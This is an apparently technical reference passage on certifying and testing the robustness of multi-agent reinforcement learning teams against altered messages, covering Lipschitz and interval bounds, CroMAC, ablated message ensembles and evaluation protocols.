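A Lipschitz certificate extends from small perturbations to arbitrary corruption because the messages have a bounded range. Suppose each agent in a team of nine averages eight messages whose entries lie between −1 and 1, and every action value, as a function of that average, has Lipschitz constant $L=1$ in the maximum norm.

An attacker who shifts all eight messages by 0.1 moves the average by at most 0.1, and each action value by at most 0.1. The action is safe if the gap exceeds 0.2. An attacker who replaces two messages entirely can change each of their numbers by at most 2, so the average moves by at most

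$$\frac{2\times 2}{8}=0.5,$$

and the action is safe if the gap exceeds 1. In general, the gap has to exceed $4LC/n$. If the attacker replaces two messages and also shifts the other six by 0.1, the average moves by at most 0.575 and the required gap is 1.15.

The receiver has to enforce the range itself by clipping every number that arrives. A limit inside the sender's encoder does not help, since an attacker on the channel can send any value the channel can carry.

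The certificate for such a receiver can cover up to three replaced messages. If all eight senders know whether the road is clear and send 1 or −1 accordingly, the average moves by 2 between the two situations. Each action value can then change by up to 2, so the gap can be as large as 2 in both situations. The certificate holds while $4C/8$ is below 2, so $C$ can be at most three. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*, the later conference version of Sun and colleagues' work on message ensembles, still limits the attacker to fewer than half of the messages, which for nine agents is also at most three.

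If only one teammate can see the road, however, the gap can be at most 0.25 on both sides, because that teammate's message moves the average by 0.25. Safety against one replaced message requires a gap above 0.5. Raising $L$ doesn't help, because it raises the required gap as well. Another aggregator wouldn't help either if the receiver has no information of its own. An attacker who replaces the one informative message with its opposite produces exactly the messages of the other situation, so the receiver can't tell the two situations apart. Certified protection against replaced messages therefore depends on redundant information.

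When only one of the eight senders has the relevant information, the receiver's decision can still be certified against bounded perturbation of all eight channels. But because the receiver averages the messages, the certificate holds only for ε below 0.125, compared with 1 if it read that sender's message directly.

### Interval bound propagation

A Lipschitz constant applies to every possible message, so it has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere. Interval bound propagation computes a bound for the particular message that arrived. It represents the possible messages by a centre $c$ and a radius $r$ for each number. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into

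$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

For the junction receiver, the centre is (0.4, 0.6) and the radius is 0.1 for both numbers. The value of stopping has centre 1.8 and radius (1 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 1.5 and 2.1. The value of going has centre 1.3 and radius (2 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.4, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.7. The intervals overlap, so there is no certificate. With an input radius of 0.05, the intervals become 1.65 to 1.95 for stopping and 1.1 to 1.5 for going, and stopping is certain to have the higher value.

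On a single layer, this is the Lipschitz calculation with a separate constant for each action. Its advantage appears when the network has activation functions. Suppose a receiver has two hidden units that apply ReLU to $m_1+m_2-0.5$ and $m_1-m_2-0.1$, and its output is the first unit plus three times the second. For the same message and a radius of 0.1, the input to the first unit lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the input to the second lies between −0.5 and −0.1. ReLU sets the second unit to zero throughout that range, so the output lies between 0.3 and 0.7, within 0.2 of its original value. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 2 × 4 = 8, which gives a looser bound of 0.8 because it includes the second unit, even though that unit is zero for every permitted message.

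Interval bounds can also be loose, because they treat the numbers in a layer as independent. Suppose $m_1$ can vary by 0.1 in either direction, two hidden units both equal $m_1$, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but its computed interval is −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate over layers, and the intervals usually become very wide unless training takes them into account. Training can narrow them by including their endpoints in the loss, since the endpoints are differentiable almost everywhere.

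### How CroMAC trains a receiver

CroMAC (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applies interval bounds to learned communication. It treats each message as a partial view of the state of the world. The receiving agent encodes each message, and its own history, as a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the state. For message $j$, this distribution has a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each latent number.

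The receiver fuses these distributions by multiplying them, a technique known as a product of experts. The result is another Gaussian, with

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_j \mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Product-of-experts fusion gives more weight to messages with smaller variances. Suppose three messages have means of 0.9, 1.1 and −1 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Their weights are 10, 10 and 1, so the third message has little effect and the fused mean is 0.90. If an attacker reduces the third message's variance to 0.1 and leaves its mean at −1, the fused mean falls to 0.33. Like attention, product-of-experts fusion therefore lets an attacker increase a message's weight by altering the message.

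CroMAC clips all the encoder's weights to $[-C_{\max}, C_{\max}]$ after each update, which bounds how fast intervals grow. In the smaller, three-agent Hallway task, $C_{\max}$ is 0.1. In a layer with 16 inputs, the absolute weights in each row then sum to at most 1.6, so the layer's output radii are at most 1.6 times its largest input radius.

The robust training takes place in the latent space and not on the messages. During centralized training, a separate encoder can see the true state $s$ and turns it into a latent vector $z_{\text{st}}$. Yuan and colleagues let every number in $z_{\text{st}}$ vary by up to $\kappa\varepsilon$, where ε is the attack budget on the messages and $\kappa$ is a constant, and pass the resulting intervals through the layers that compute the action values. If $a$ is the chosen action, training minimizes the overlap loss

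$$\sum_i\sum_y \max\big(0,\,Q_i(a)-Q_i(y)\big)\;\max\big(0,\,\overline{Q}_i(y)-\underline{Q}_i(a)\big),$$

averaged over experience, where $i$ runs over the agents, $y$ over the actions, and the bars mark the upper and lower ends of an interval. In the junction example with a radius of 0.1, going is worth 0.5 less than stopping and the intervals overlap by 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2, so the loss is 0.1. With a radius of 0.05 it is zero.

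Multiplying by the difference in value means that pairs of almost equally good actions add very little to the loss. This improves on a plain smoothness penalty if the estimated values are right. Yuan and colleagues add the loss only once ordinary training is stable, after 0.7 to 1 million steps, because it hinders early learning.

The receiver cannot see the state when the team acts alone, so the fused message has to replace the state's latent vector, $z_{\text{st}}$. Training therefore also minimizes the KL divergence between the distributions of the two. The gradient of this term reaches only the message encoder, so the term trains that encoder to match the state encoder's output without adjusting the state encoder to what the messages can convey.

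Yuan and colleagues illustrate the result with two steps of a Hallway episode. Two agents are one step from the goal and should stay still until a third, two steps away, catches up and all three can go left together. Without robust training, altered messages push the fused vector outside its normal range, and one of the waiting agents goes right. With CroMAC, the vector stays within its bounds and the agents choose the same actions as without an attack.

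### Does CroMAC certify its decisions?

Yuan and colleagues describe the lower bounds on action values as guaranteed. For that to be true of the messages, the fused vector would have to stay within $\kappa\varepsilon$ of $z_{\text{st}}$ for every permitted attack. Let $e$ be the distance between the two vectors when nobody attacks, and let $r$ be the furthest that an attack can move the fused vector. The intervals around $z_{\text{st}}$ cover all permitted messages if

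$$e+r\le\kappa\varepsilon.$$

CroMAC does not bound $e$. Minimizing a KL divergence makes the two distributions similar on average, but the error can still be large in a few situations. The messages may also lack information that the state contains, in which case no encoder can eliminate the distance.

Nor does the derivation establish the limit on $r$. It considers the fused variance and an encoder with a single layer, whose output for message $j$ is $Wm_j+b$. Yuan and colleagues bound the error by $1/N$ times the difference between the largest upper end and the smallest lower end among all the messages' variances. If neuron $p$ produces the largest and neuron $q$ the smallest, this difference contains the radii $|W|_p\varepsilon$ and $|W|_q\varepsilon$. The two should add, because subtracting a lower end adds its radius. In the preprint that Yuan and colleagues posted in May 2023, the line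 that defines the difference has the correct signs, but the next line subtracts one radius from the other. They conclude that the error is at most

$$\frac{\big\||W|_p-|W|_q\big\|_1}{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

If the same neuron produces both extremes, the printed formula gives zero for any ε, which would mean that no attack could change the fused variance. With the correct sign, the constant in that case is $2\|W_p\|_1/N$. For a single layer with Hallway's 16 inputs and weight limit of 0.1, three agents and a budget of 0.5, the corrected term can reach 0.53.

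Even with the sign corrected, the bound doesn't show that the error is at most a constant times ε, because it also includes the differences between honest messages, which remain when ε is zero. Suppose three messages have variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which give a fused variance of 0.125. With no attack the error is zero, but the bound is (1 − 0.2)/3 = 0.27. If each variance can shift by 0.05, the bound rises to 0.30, although the fused variance stays between 0.101 and 0.148.

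Other steps are missing too. Yuan and colleagues prove the bound only for the variance, but the latent vector depends mainly on the fused mean, which itself depends on how the variances change its weights. The one-layer formula does not cover the encoder in their experiments, which has a hidden layer. The variance bound also requires the lower end of every interval to be positive. If a receiver acts on a random sample from the fused Gaussian rather than on its mean, no finite interval can contain every possible sample.

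Yuan and colleagues choose the constant $\kappa$ by experiment rather than deriving it, and they call the bound from the clipped weights approximate. They report that 3 works best for the smaller Hallway task, but their table of settings lists 5. A proof would require calculating $\kappa$ from the trained weights, and $\kappa$ would have to be larger whenever training made the encoder more sensitive.

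The intervals are also hard to separate under the Hallway settings, where $\kappa=5$ and a budget of 0.5 allow each latent number to move by up to 2.5 in either direction. Training pulls the latent codes towards a standard normal distribution, for which about 99% of values lie between −2.5 and 2.5. Unless the codes spread well beyond that, a receiver that chose the same action over the whole range could hardly use its messages. In this task the overlap loss probably acts as a strong regularizer, and many decisions remain without a certificate even in the latent space.

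CroMAC may still resist real attacks well, and its success rates under attack are evidence that it does. Those rates do not establish a certificate, which would require counting the decisions whose intervals do not overlap.

A developer could obtain a genuine certificate from much the same network. The receiver would place an interval of radius ε around every number in the messages it received, then pass the intervals through the encoder, the fusion step and the action-value layers. The fused variance rises whenever any single variance rises, so the upper ends of the variance intervals give its exact maximum and the lower ends its exact minimum. The fused mean is largest when messages with high means get their largest weights and the others get their smallest, and sorting the means finds the dividing point. If the lower end of the chosen action's value interval exceeds the upper end of every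 other action's interval, the attack cannot have changed the decision. This check uses neither the true state nor $\kappa$, so it would remain valid even if the two latent vectors matched imperfectly.

### From one action to an episode

A certificate for one action shows that the attacker cannot change that action at that moment, but it does not show whether the action is good or how much reward the team will earn by the end of the episode.

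If every decision in an episode has a certificate, the attack cannot change the return. The agents' first actions are the same with and without the attack, so given the same random events, they reach the same next state and send the same messages. The same reasoning applies to each later step. The guarantee also requires that altered messages do not affect the agents' memory. CroMAC meets this condition because its histories contain only observations and actions.

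A guarantee for a whole episode requires a certificate for every decision. If an attack changes even one action, the agents may end up in a situation that the unattacked episode never reaches, and the certificates computed along that episode no longer apply. Uncertified decisions are hard to avoid because an episode contains so many decisions. If nine agents act for 40 steps and each decision independently has a 99% chance of being certified, only 2.7% of episodes are certified throughout.

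Conversely, a decision without a certificate may do no harm, since many of the changed actions in Standen and colleagues' traffic junction experiments barely reduced the team's performance.

Bounding the return therefore requires an account of what happens after an action changes. The Lipschitz constant offers a rough one if the action values are exact and optimal. The attacked receiver picks the action that looks best after the attack, and its true value can be at most $2L\varepsilon$ below the best one. A loss of that size at every step, discounted by $\gamma$, adds up to at most

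$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, so the bound is meaningful but not tight. The smoothness theorem of Bukharin and colleagues makes no assumption about optimal values, and its bound has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator.

In a team, even the simpler bound is not in units of team return. Yuan and colleagues built CroMAC mainly on QMIX, an algorithm that trains each agent's action values through a mixing network that combines them into one value for the team. An agent's own values only need to rank its actions correctly, so when two of them differ by 0.5, the wrong choice does not necessarily lower the team's return by 0.5. The effect may depend on what the other agents do.

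The alternative is to trace the consequences of an attack explicitly, as Mu and colleagues do in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They certify a team's robustness at each state, then use a tree search to find a lower bound on the team's reward under the smallest certified perturbation. They tested the method on QMIX and a related algorithm, in two environments with two and four agents. The computation needed for such a search can grow quickly. If an attack leaves each of four agents with two possible actions, one time step has 16 possible outcomes, and five such steps have more than a million.

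## How should robustness to altered messages be tested?

Most trained defences come without a certificate, so developers test them by attacking the finished team. Such a test can prove that a team is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. If $J(\pi,v)$ is the return of a team with policy $\pi$ under attack $v$, then for any attack $\hat v$ that a tester tries,

$$\min_v J(\pi,v)\le J(\pi,\hat v).$$

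The return measured under attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. A team can maintain its return because the search for harmful messages was poor, the gradients guiding that search were uninformative, or the changed actions were as good as the originals.

### Attack success and attack impact

Standen and colleagues distinguish an attack's success from its impact. An attack succeeds when it changes the victim's action, and its success rate is the share of attacked time steps on which this happens. Its impact is the harm to the team's performance, such as a lower return.

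The table shows how much the two can differ. Its results come from the larger traffic-junction game, in which up to 20 agents cross four intersections and each collision carries a penalty of 10. The agents shared their raw observations, and every attack altered messages on about 75% of time steps.

| How the attack chose its moments and victims | Actions changed | Collisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
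| No attack | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest action value | 100% | 0.17 | −29.2 |
| Skew of the action values | 100% | 0.22 | −30.8 |
| Highest action value | 100% | 1.52 | −43.6 |
| Size of the receiver's gradient | 99% | 14.06 | −177.6 |
| Gap between highest and lowest action value | 96% | 22.0 | −261.1 |

The attack with the lowest success rate did the most damage, so counting only changed actions would have ranked these attacks in almost the reverse order of the damage they did.

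Return is also a flawed measure because it combines the loss from a wrong action with the loss from handling the aftermath badly. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) suggest measuring regret when an attacker forces an agent's action. Regret is how much worse the action taken was than the best one available, judged in hindsight. Regret at the moment of attack measures how much harm the worst action can do, and regret in the steps that follow measures how well the agent copes with a situation it would not normally have reached.

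The same measure works for altered messages. In the invented junction example, the car that goes instead of stopping has a regret of 0.5. A tester with a simulator can measure regret without the agents' value estimates by saving the state, running the episode once with each action, and comparing the returns.

### Attacks guided by the receiver's gradient

In their 2026 experiments, Standen and colleagues let an attacker with full knowledge of the agents' networks score message $j$ by adding up the absolute gradient of its loss over the numbers in the message:

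$$P_j=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j,k}}\right|.$$

The attacker selects the highest-scoring messages for each agent, picks the agent whose selected messages have the largest total score, and alters those messages only when that total exceeds a threshold.

Standen and colleagues compare three losses. The usual untargeted loss makes the original action less probable. Their maximum loss makes the worst action more probable, and their weighted loss raises the probability of each action in proportion to how much worse it is than the best. (The printed formula for the maximum loss contains the largest difference in value where the worst action's value should be, probably by mistake.)

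They tested the attacks in five environments. In the navigation game, three agents look for a location and gather there. In two predator–prey games, three agents cooperate to catch six randomly moving prey, and one version adds diagonal moves. The smaller junction game has up to five agents and one intersection. In each environment, agents either shared observations or communicated through the four learned symbols, a method called RIAL. Attacks occurred on about 25%, 50% or 75% of time steps, giving 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 scenarios.

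The baseline attacks used the action values to choose when and whom to attack, picked messages at random and used the untargeted loss. Standen and colleagues report that their own attacks had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, where they improved on the baselines by a mean of 42%. They do not specify whether the 42% refers to the best baseline or to an average of them. In the printed results, one of their attacks did the most damage in 11 of the 15 scenarios with shared observations. In those 11, their most damaging attack reduced the reward by 6% to 72% more than the best baseline did, with a median of 17%.

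Choosing messages by gradient did at least about as much damage as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30 scenarios. The benefit was clearest in the diagonal predator–prey game at the highest attack frequency, where the maximum loss reduced the reward from 35.6 to 23.2 with random messages and to 19.4 with selected ones. When the agents used symbols, it reduced the reward from 35.5 to 33.7 with random messages and to 29.7 with selected ones. None of the baselines had a significant effect on the team that used symbols, so testing with the baselines alone would have made that team appear robust.

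No single attack did the most damage in every setting. The untargeted loss did slightly more damage than the new losses in the other predator–prey game, and a baseline attack did the most in the larger junction game at the highest frequency.

### Why timing mattered in the junction games

In the larger junction game, two attacks used random messages and the untargeted loss but differed in how they chose when to attack and which agents to target. The reward stayed near −31 at all three attack frequencies when the choice was based on the gradient of that loss. It fell to −111, −189 and −261 as the frequency rose when the choice was based on the gap between the action values.

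A short derivation made for this reference explains the difference. With two actions, let $\ell$ be the lead of the better one and $p=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ its probability under a softmax. The gradients of the two losses have sizes

$$\|\nabla L_{\text{untargeted}}\|=(1-p)\,\|\nabla\ell\|,\qquad \|\nabla L_{\text{maximum}}\|=p\,\|\nabla\ell\|.$$

If going would cause a collision with a penalty of 10, the lead of stopping is about 10 and $1-p$ is about 0.00005. The untargeted gradient nearly vanishes when a wrong action would do the most harm. It is relatively large when the receiver is almost indifferent, so an attacker guided by it changes many actions that hardly matter.

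Both gradients point in the same direction, so the two losses produce the same altered message if every gradient step has a fixed length. Any advantage of the maximum loss in this game then comes from better timing and a better choice of victim. With only two actions, the weighted and maximum losses are also identical, yet the attacks that used them produced rewards of −169.8 and −152.2 at the lowest frequency. That difference must come from chance or from slightly different attack frequencies, so a gap of this size between two other attacks in the same game would be weak evidence that one is stronger.

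### When a gradient hides a weakness

A vanishing gradient can also make a vulnerable receiver look robust. Suppose training multiplies the action values in the invented junction example by 1,000 without changing any choice. The lead is now 500, and the probability of going is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient of the untargeted loss is then exactly zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the message unchanged. An attacker that follows the gradient of the lead instead finds the damaging shift immediately.

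Rounding has a similar effect. Standen and colleagues suggest that a receiver could replace each altered symbol with the nearest valid one, which would remove small perturbations and force the attacker to replace whole messages. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so a gradient attack would fail even at budgets large enough to turn one symbol into another. With four symbols and two incoming messages, a tester can try all 16 combinations instead.

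These failures matter for smoothness penalties because the score $P_j$ is a sum of absolute gradients, and the gradient form of the penalty reduces the same kind of sum. Smoothing therefore weakens the signal these attacks use to choose messages, victims and moments. If a tester reuses the threshold from an undefended team, the attack will strike a smoothed team less often, and the team will look more robust than it is. Standen and colleagues set thresholds separately to reach comparable attack frequencies, and tests of defences need the same precaution.

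They attacked only undefended teams, so their results do not show whether smoothing helps. A direct test would train two sets of teams that differ only in the smoothness penalty, with message size fixed, and attack both at the same frequencies. The first attack would use the receiver's gradient to decide both when to attack and what message to send. In the second, the tester would pick the moments by the gap in action values and search for harmful messages without gradients, for instance by trying many candidates or by reinforcement learning. If the smoothed teams do better against both attacks, the penalty has probably made them less sensitive to altered messages, but if they do better only against the first, it has mostly hidden the gradient.

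A tester can also compute alterations using an unsmoothed receiver and send them to the smoothed one. Any damage would reveal a real weakness, but such transferred attacks often fail even against undefended networks, so a lack of damage would be little evidence of robustness.

### A minimum protocol

The following tests would rule out the most common false impressions of robustness:

1. Measure the return over several budgets. The attacker's budget includes the size of each change, the number of messages it alters, and how often it attacks. AME needs tests with different numbers of replaced messages, while CroMAC needs different values of ε.
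2. Include attacks that training did not use, and take them from different families. A gradient attack, a learned attacker, random valid messages and missing messages make a reasonable set. MA3C's unseen attackers were new individuals from a familiar family, which is an easier test.
3. Freeze the finished defence and train new attackers against it. They should have access to every part of the defence, including any filter or detector.
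4. Train another team without messages and report its return alongside the others.
5. Repeat the training of both the defence and its competitors with different random seeds, and show the result of every run.

Tests should vary the attack budget, partly because more frequent attacks do not always do more damage. In the larger junction game, the attack with the maximum loss lowered the reward to −218.4 when applied on half of the steps, but only to −177.6 when applied on three quarters. The largest budget should give the attacker complete control of every message, so that the worst-case return cannot exceed the best return possible without messages. If a team's return stays well above that of the no-communication baseline under such an attack, the attack is too weak or the baseline team is poorly trained.

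The baseline also exposes defences that work by ignoring messages. Let $R_0$ be the return without messages, $R_1$ the return of an undefended team that nobody attacks, and $R_a$ the return of the defended team under attack. The share of the benefit of communication that survives is

$$\rho=\frac{R_a-R_0}{R_1-R_0}.$$

In an invented example with $R_0=70$ and $R_1=100$, one defended team earns 72 without an attack and 69 under attack, while another earns 90 and 82. The first loses only 3 points to the attack and the second loses 8, but $\rho$ is −0.03 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Switching off a trained team's messages would not give $R_0$, because doing so measures how the team copes with unfamiliar input.

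Retraining the attacker takes the most computation of these tests, and it can change the conclusion, as Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) found with their message filter. But a learned attacker may fail only because its training went badly, so a tester should first confirm that the same procedure can defeat an undefended team. Training several attackers from different random starts makes a missed weakness less likely. The tester should then report the team's return under the most damaging attacker, measured again on new episodes. Without that second measurement, if 20 attackers are equally strong, chance alone will make the lowest average return about 1.9 standard errors too low.

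The number of training runs a comparison needs depends on how much their results vary. If success rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, seven runs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.1. In one of MA3C's comparisons, the single-attacker teams had a standard deviation of 0.42. With that much variation, five runs give an interval of ±0.52, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 70. An average can also hide occasional failures. If one training run in five produces a fragile team, there is about a one-in-three chance that five runs will include no fragile teams. Running more test episodes doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same teams more precisely. Standen and colleagues use a significance test to compare attacks, but they do not report how many separately trained teams they attacked.

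### How the protocol compares with the survey

A 2023 survey preprint by Standen, Kim and Szabo supports the first two tests most directly. They describe attacks by magnitude, tempo and scope, and criticize the many defences that researchers evaluated only against the attack each was meant to stop. They also argue that an attacker may have no reason to keep changes to messages small, because people often cannot read the messages. ACM Computing Surveys published the final version in 2025 as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

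The preprint recommends measuring how a defence affects performance when nobody attacks. The protocol needs this measurement too. Of the 28 entries in the preprint's tables of defences, 13 list the effect on performance as "not evaluated". The preprint covers retraining in less detail. It warns that attackers of image classifiers and similar systems have learned to evade detectors, and that nobody seemed to have considered this in reinforcement learning. It does not recommend a no-communication baseline or a minimum number of training runs.

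The preprint also suggests harder tests. An attacker could switch victims during an episode, which might reveal weaknesses in defences that assume a fixed pattern of attack. The attacker could also combine altered messages with hostile actions in the environment. If the receiver has memory, a tester could attack for a single step and then track the return for the rest of the episode.

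## How does trained robustness compare with certified message ensembles?

Each approach does better under the threat model it was designed for. Ablated message ensembles (AME) protect a receiver when an attacker replaces a few messages and the others carry overlapping information. Training for robustness works better when an attacker changes every message slightly. Two papers from 2022 and 2023 seem to disagree about which approach is stronger because they tested different attacks.

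### How AME chooses an action

AME needs no attacker during training. At each step, the receiver draws k of its N − 1 messages at random and acts on those and its own history, so it learns to act well on any k honest messages. At deployment, the same network computes an action for every possible subset of k messages. The agent then takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median in each coordinate if they are continuous.

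Suppose a team has nine agents, an attacker replaces two of the eight messages that one agent receives, and k is 2. The numbers of subsets in total and without a false message are

$$\binom{8}{2}=28,\qquad \binom{6}{2}=15.$$

The other 13 subsets contain at least one false message. Because the 15 clean subsets make up more than half of the 28, the median must lie between the lowest and highest values they produce. A vote also requires the winning action to get more than 13 votes, so that at least one vote for it comes from a clean subset. The agent can count the votes at every step without knowing which messages are false.

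A larger k gives the network more information but leaves a smaller share of clean subsets. For eight messages, these are the largest values of k that keep clean subsets in the majority:

| Replaced messages | Largest k | All subsets | Clean subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56 | 35 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

If four messages are replaced, only half of the subsets are clean even when k = 1, so C must be less than (N − 1)/2.

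### What the certificate covers

A Lipschitz certificate shows that an attack leaves the action unchanged. AME's certificate shows only that some clean subset would have led to the chosen action. With 14 votes, 13 could come from subsets with false messages and one from a clean subset whose suggestion the other 14 clean subsets reject. A guarantee that the vote has not changed at all would be much harder to get. The attacker can move 13 votes from the original winner to its closest rival, so with 28 subsets the original vote would have to be unanimous. (This calculation, like the others in this section that do not name a source, is elementary and made for this reference.)

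The weaker certificate has the advantage of covering a whole episode. If the vote condition holds at every step, the agent takes only actions that it could have taken on a random clean subset. Sun and colleagues conclude that its return under attack cannot fall below the lowest return that the trained network could earn with honest messages and the unluckiest draws. A developer can estimate that minimum before any attack, but it may be well below the average return. In a long episode, the vote condition is also as hard to meet at every step as the condition for a Lipschitz certificate.

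Continuous actions always meet their condition when k is small enough, but their guarantee on return is looser. Suppose any two actions within the clean range differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ in immediate reward, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total. The attack and the use of a median can then lower the return by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

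where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $V_{\max}$ is 100. If $\epsilon_P$ is just 0.01, the allowed loss is already 99, even when the immediate rewards are identical.

A median action can also be worse than every action it is computed from. If half of the clean subsets steer a robot left around an obstacle and half steer it right, the median may send it straight ahead. Sun and colleagues acknowledge such cases but consider actions within the clean range relatively safe in many practical problems, such as driving a car when the clean subsets give speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour.

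### How much the messages have to overlap

AME assumes that honest messages usually contain overlapping information and so lead to similar decisions. The example with 28 subsets shows how much overlap it needs. If only one of the eight senders knows about an approaching car, its message appears in seven subsets. The other 21 will probably agree on whatever the agent does without the warning, so they outvote those seven even when nobody attacks. With two informed senders, 13 subsets contain a warning, which is still less than half, and with three, 18 subsets do, which is a majority.

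An attack raises the requirement. If two false messages can determine the vote of all 13 subsets that contain at least one of them, the right action needs at least 14 of the 15 clean votes to win. If one warning in a subset is enough for the right decision, at least four of the six honest senders must have sent a warning.

### What a decision costs

Training AME takes no more computation than training an ordinary policy, but each decision requires one pass through the network for every subset of k messages. This takes little computation with nine agents but can become impractical for larger teams when k is as large as possible. Sun and colleagues note that with 30 agents and three false messages, the largest permitted k is 5, which means 118,755 passes per decision. With k = 1 there would be only 29 passes, but each would use a single message.

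For large teams, Sun and colleagues suggest drawing D of the subsets at random. The guarantee then holds only with some probability. In the nine-agent example, clean subsets have a narrow majority, so if the agent draws five of the 28, there is only a 57% chance that most of them are clean. Sun and colleagues object to an earlier method of randomized ablation because its probability of success shrinks over many time steps, but the same objection applies to their sampled version.

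They also propose detecting false messages first. A network trained with k = 1 outputs an action for each message, and a message is suspicious if its action is far from the median. Over 20 episodes, two compromised senders stood out from six honest ones. The test did not include an attacker trained to avoid standing out, so it gives little evidence of how well the detector works against an attacker who knows about it.

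### AME's results under attack

Sun and colleagues tested AME in three environments, using k = 2 and averaging over five random seeds. They give the results as charts.

In the food-search game FoodCollector, an agent loses 0.5 at each step until it eats its own food, and loses 1 more when it touches poison. It remembers the latest message from every teammate, so several reports about the same food can accumulate. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, and each loses reward when its stock does not match demand. The distributors all sample the same underlying demand, so their messages are noisy estimates of the same quantities, which suits AME very well. In the third environment, nine agents see small patches of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and exchange learned messages to identify it.

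Some attackers used fixed rules, such as sending random values or swapping the most and least popular products. Others learned with PPO to minimize the victim's reward. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, the AME team earned about as much with one or two false messages as with none. With three false messages, more than the guarantee for k = 2 covers, it also did better than the other teams. In the digit task, the AME team stayed robust against learned attackers, while the undefended team's precision fell sharply.

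AME also performed well in the digit task when six of the eight messages were random, which leaves only one of the 28 subsets clean. Random messages probably do little harm because they don't push the votes in a common direction, so this result is weak evidence of how AME would perform against six attackers who coordinate.

The learned attackers in FoodCollector choose their messages from their own observations, which makes them weaker than the attacker the theory allows. In InventoryManager, a learned attacker can change only how demand divides among the products, not the total. The discrete-action results are good evidence that AME resists these learned attackers, but they do not show how many decisions were certified, because Sun and colleagues do not report how often the winning action had more than 13 votes.

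Part of AME's benefit also comes from using fewer messages. In FoodCollector, AME did much better under attack than the undefended team even with D = 1, when the agent acts on a single random pair of messages without a vote. With two attackers, 54% of random pairs contain no false message.

In the abstract of the ICLR 2023 version, as in the preprint, Sun and colleagues claim that the ensemble is certifiably robust whatever the attack algorithm and that experiments in several environments confirm its robustness.

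### Was the adversarial-training baseline strong enough?

Sun and colleagues compared AME with adversarial training, in which agents trained in alternation against two learned attackers. Adversarial training did no better than training without a defence, and both sometimes left agents earning less reward than agents that did not communicate.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the agents could not adapt because the team was large, the agents did not know which channels were false, and the changes to the messages were large. They did not test these explanations separately. The size of the changes is a plausible cause, since each number in a FoodCollector message can move by up to 2, which is 20 times the limit in the vehicle experiments where Tu and colleagues found adversarial training so effective. The number of agents is less convincing on its own, because MA3C also improved larger teams,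 though its gain for the 11-unit team was small.

The training procedure was also weaker than the best available. In FoodCollector, it alternated between training the agent and training the attackers every 200 epochs for ten iterations, so the agents faced only a short sequence of opponents. It didn't reuse old attackers, which the game-based method of Xue and colleagues already did, and it had no population of varied attackers like the one MA3C later used. In InventoryManager, it alternated for only five more rounds after the initial training.

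The description of the InventoryManager baseline is also contradictory. The researchers first write that they shuffled the messages so that they could train with a fixed set of attackers, but then write that they did not shuffle them for either the undefended or the adversarially trained agents. This matters because without shuffling, an agent can learn to distrust two particular channels and remain vulnerable on the other seven.

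AME's success suggests that the problem was in the training rather than the goal. An ensemble is one way to turn eight messages into an action, and a large enough ordinary network could represent the same rule. Perfect adversarial training would therefore find a policy at least as good as AME against the worst attack. The FoodCollector network had two hidden layers of 64 units and received all the messages side by side, so it had to learn how to compare them and discard outliers, while AME has that comparison built in.

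A population of attackers might have narrowed the gap, but no published result shows that it would have closed it. MA3C's advantage over a single attacker varied widely between tasks, and its attackers could only make bounded changes. Sun and colleagues also used a harder test than MA3C's, because they trained attackers specifically to defeat each victim. Their experiment shows that one short form of alternating training fails against arbitrary corruption, but it doesn't show that adversarial training in general must fail.

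### CroMAC's comparison with AME

Yuan and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2023. They compared AME with CroMAC, which trains a receiver using interval bounds, against an attacker that slightly altered every message. The table gives success rates under attack, with the reported spreads. The FGSM columns run from the smallest budget to the largest, and the middle column uses the training budget.

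| Task and method | Random | PGD | FGSM, smallest | FGSM, small | FGSM, training budget | FGSM, large | FGSM, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, CroMAC | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.13 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.66 ± 0.39 |
| Hallway, AME | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.20 | 0.66 ± 0.34 | 0.61 ± 0.34 | 0.62 ± 0.31 | 0.36 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.20 |
| Foraging, CroMAC | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.64 ± 0.13 | 0.43 ± 0.15 | 0.30 ± 0.08 |
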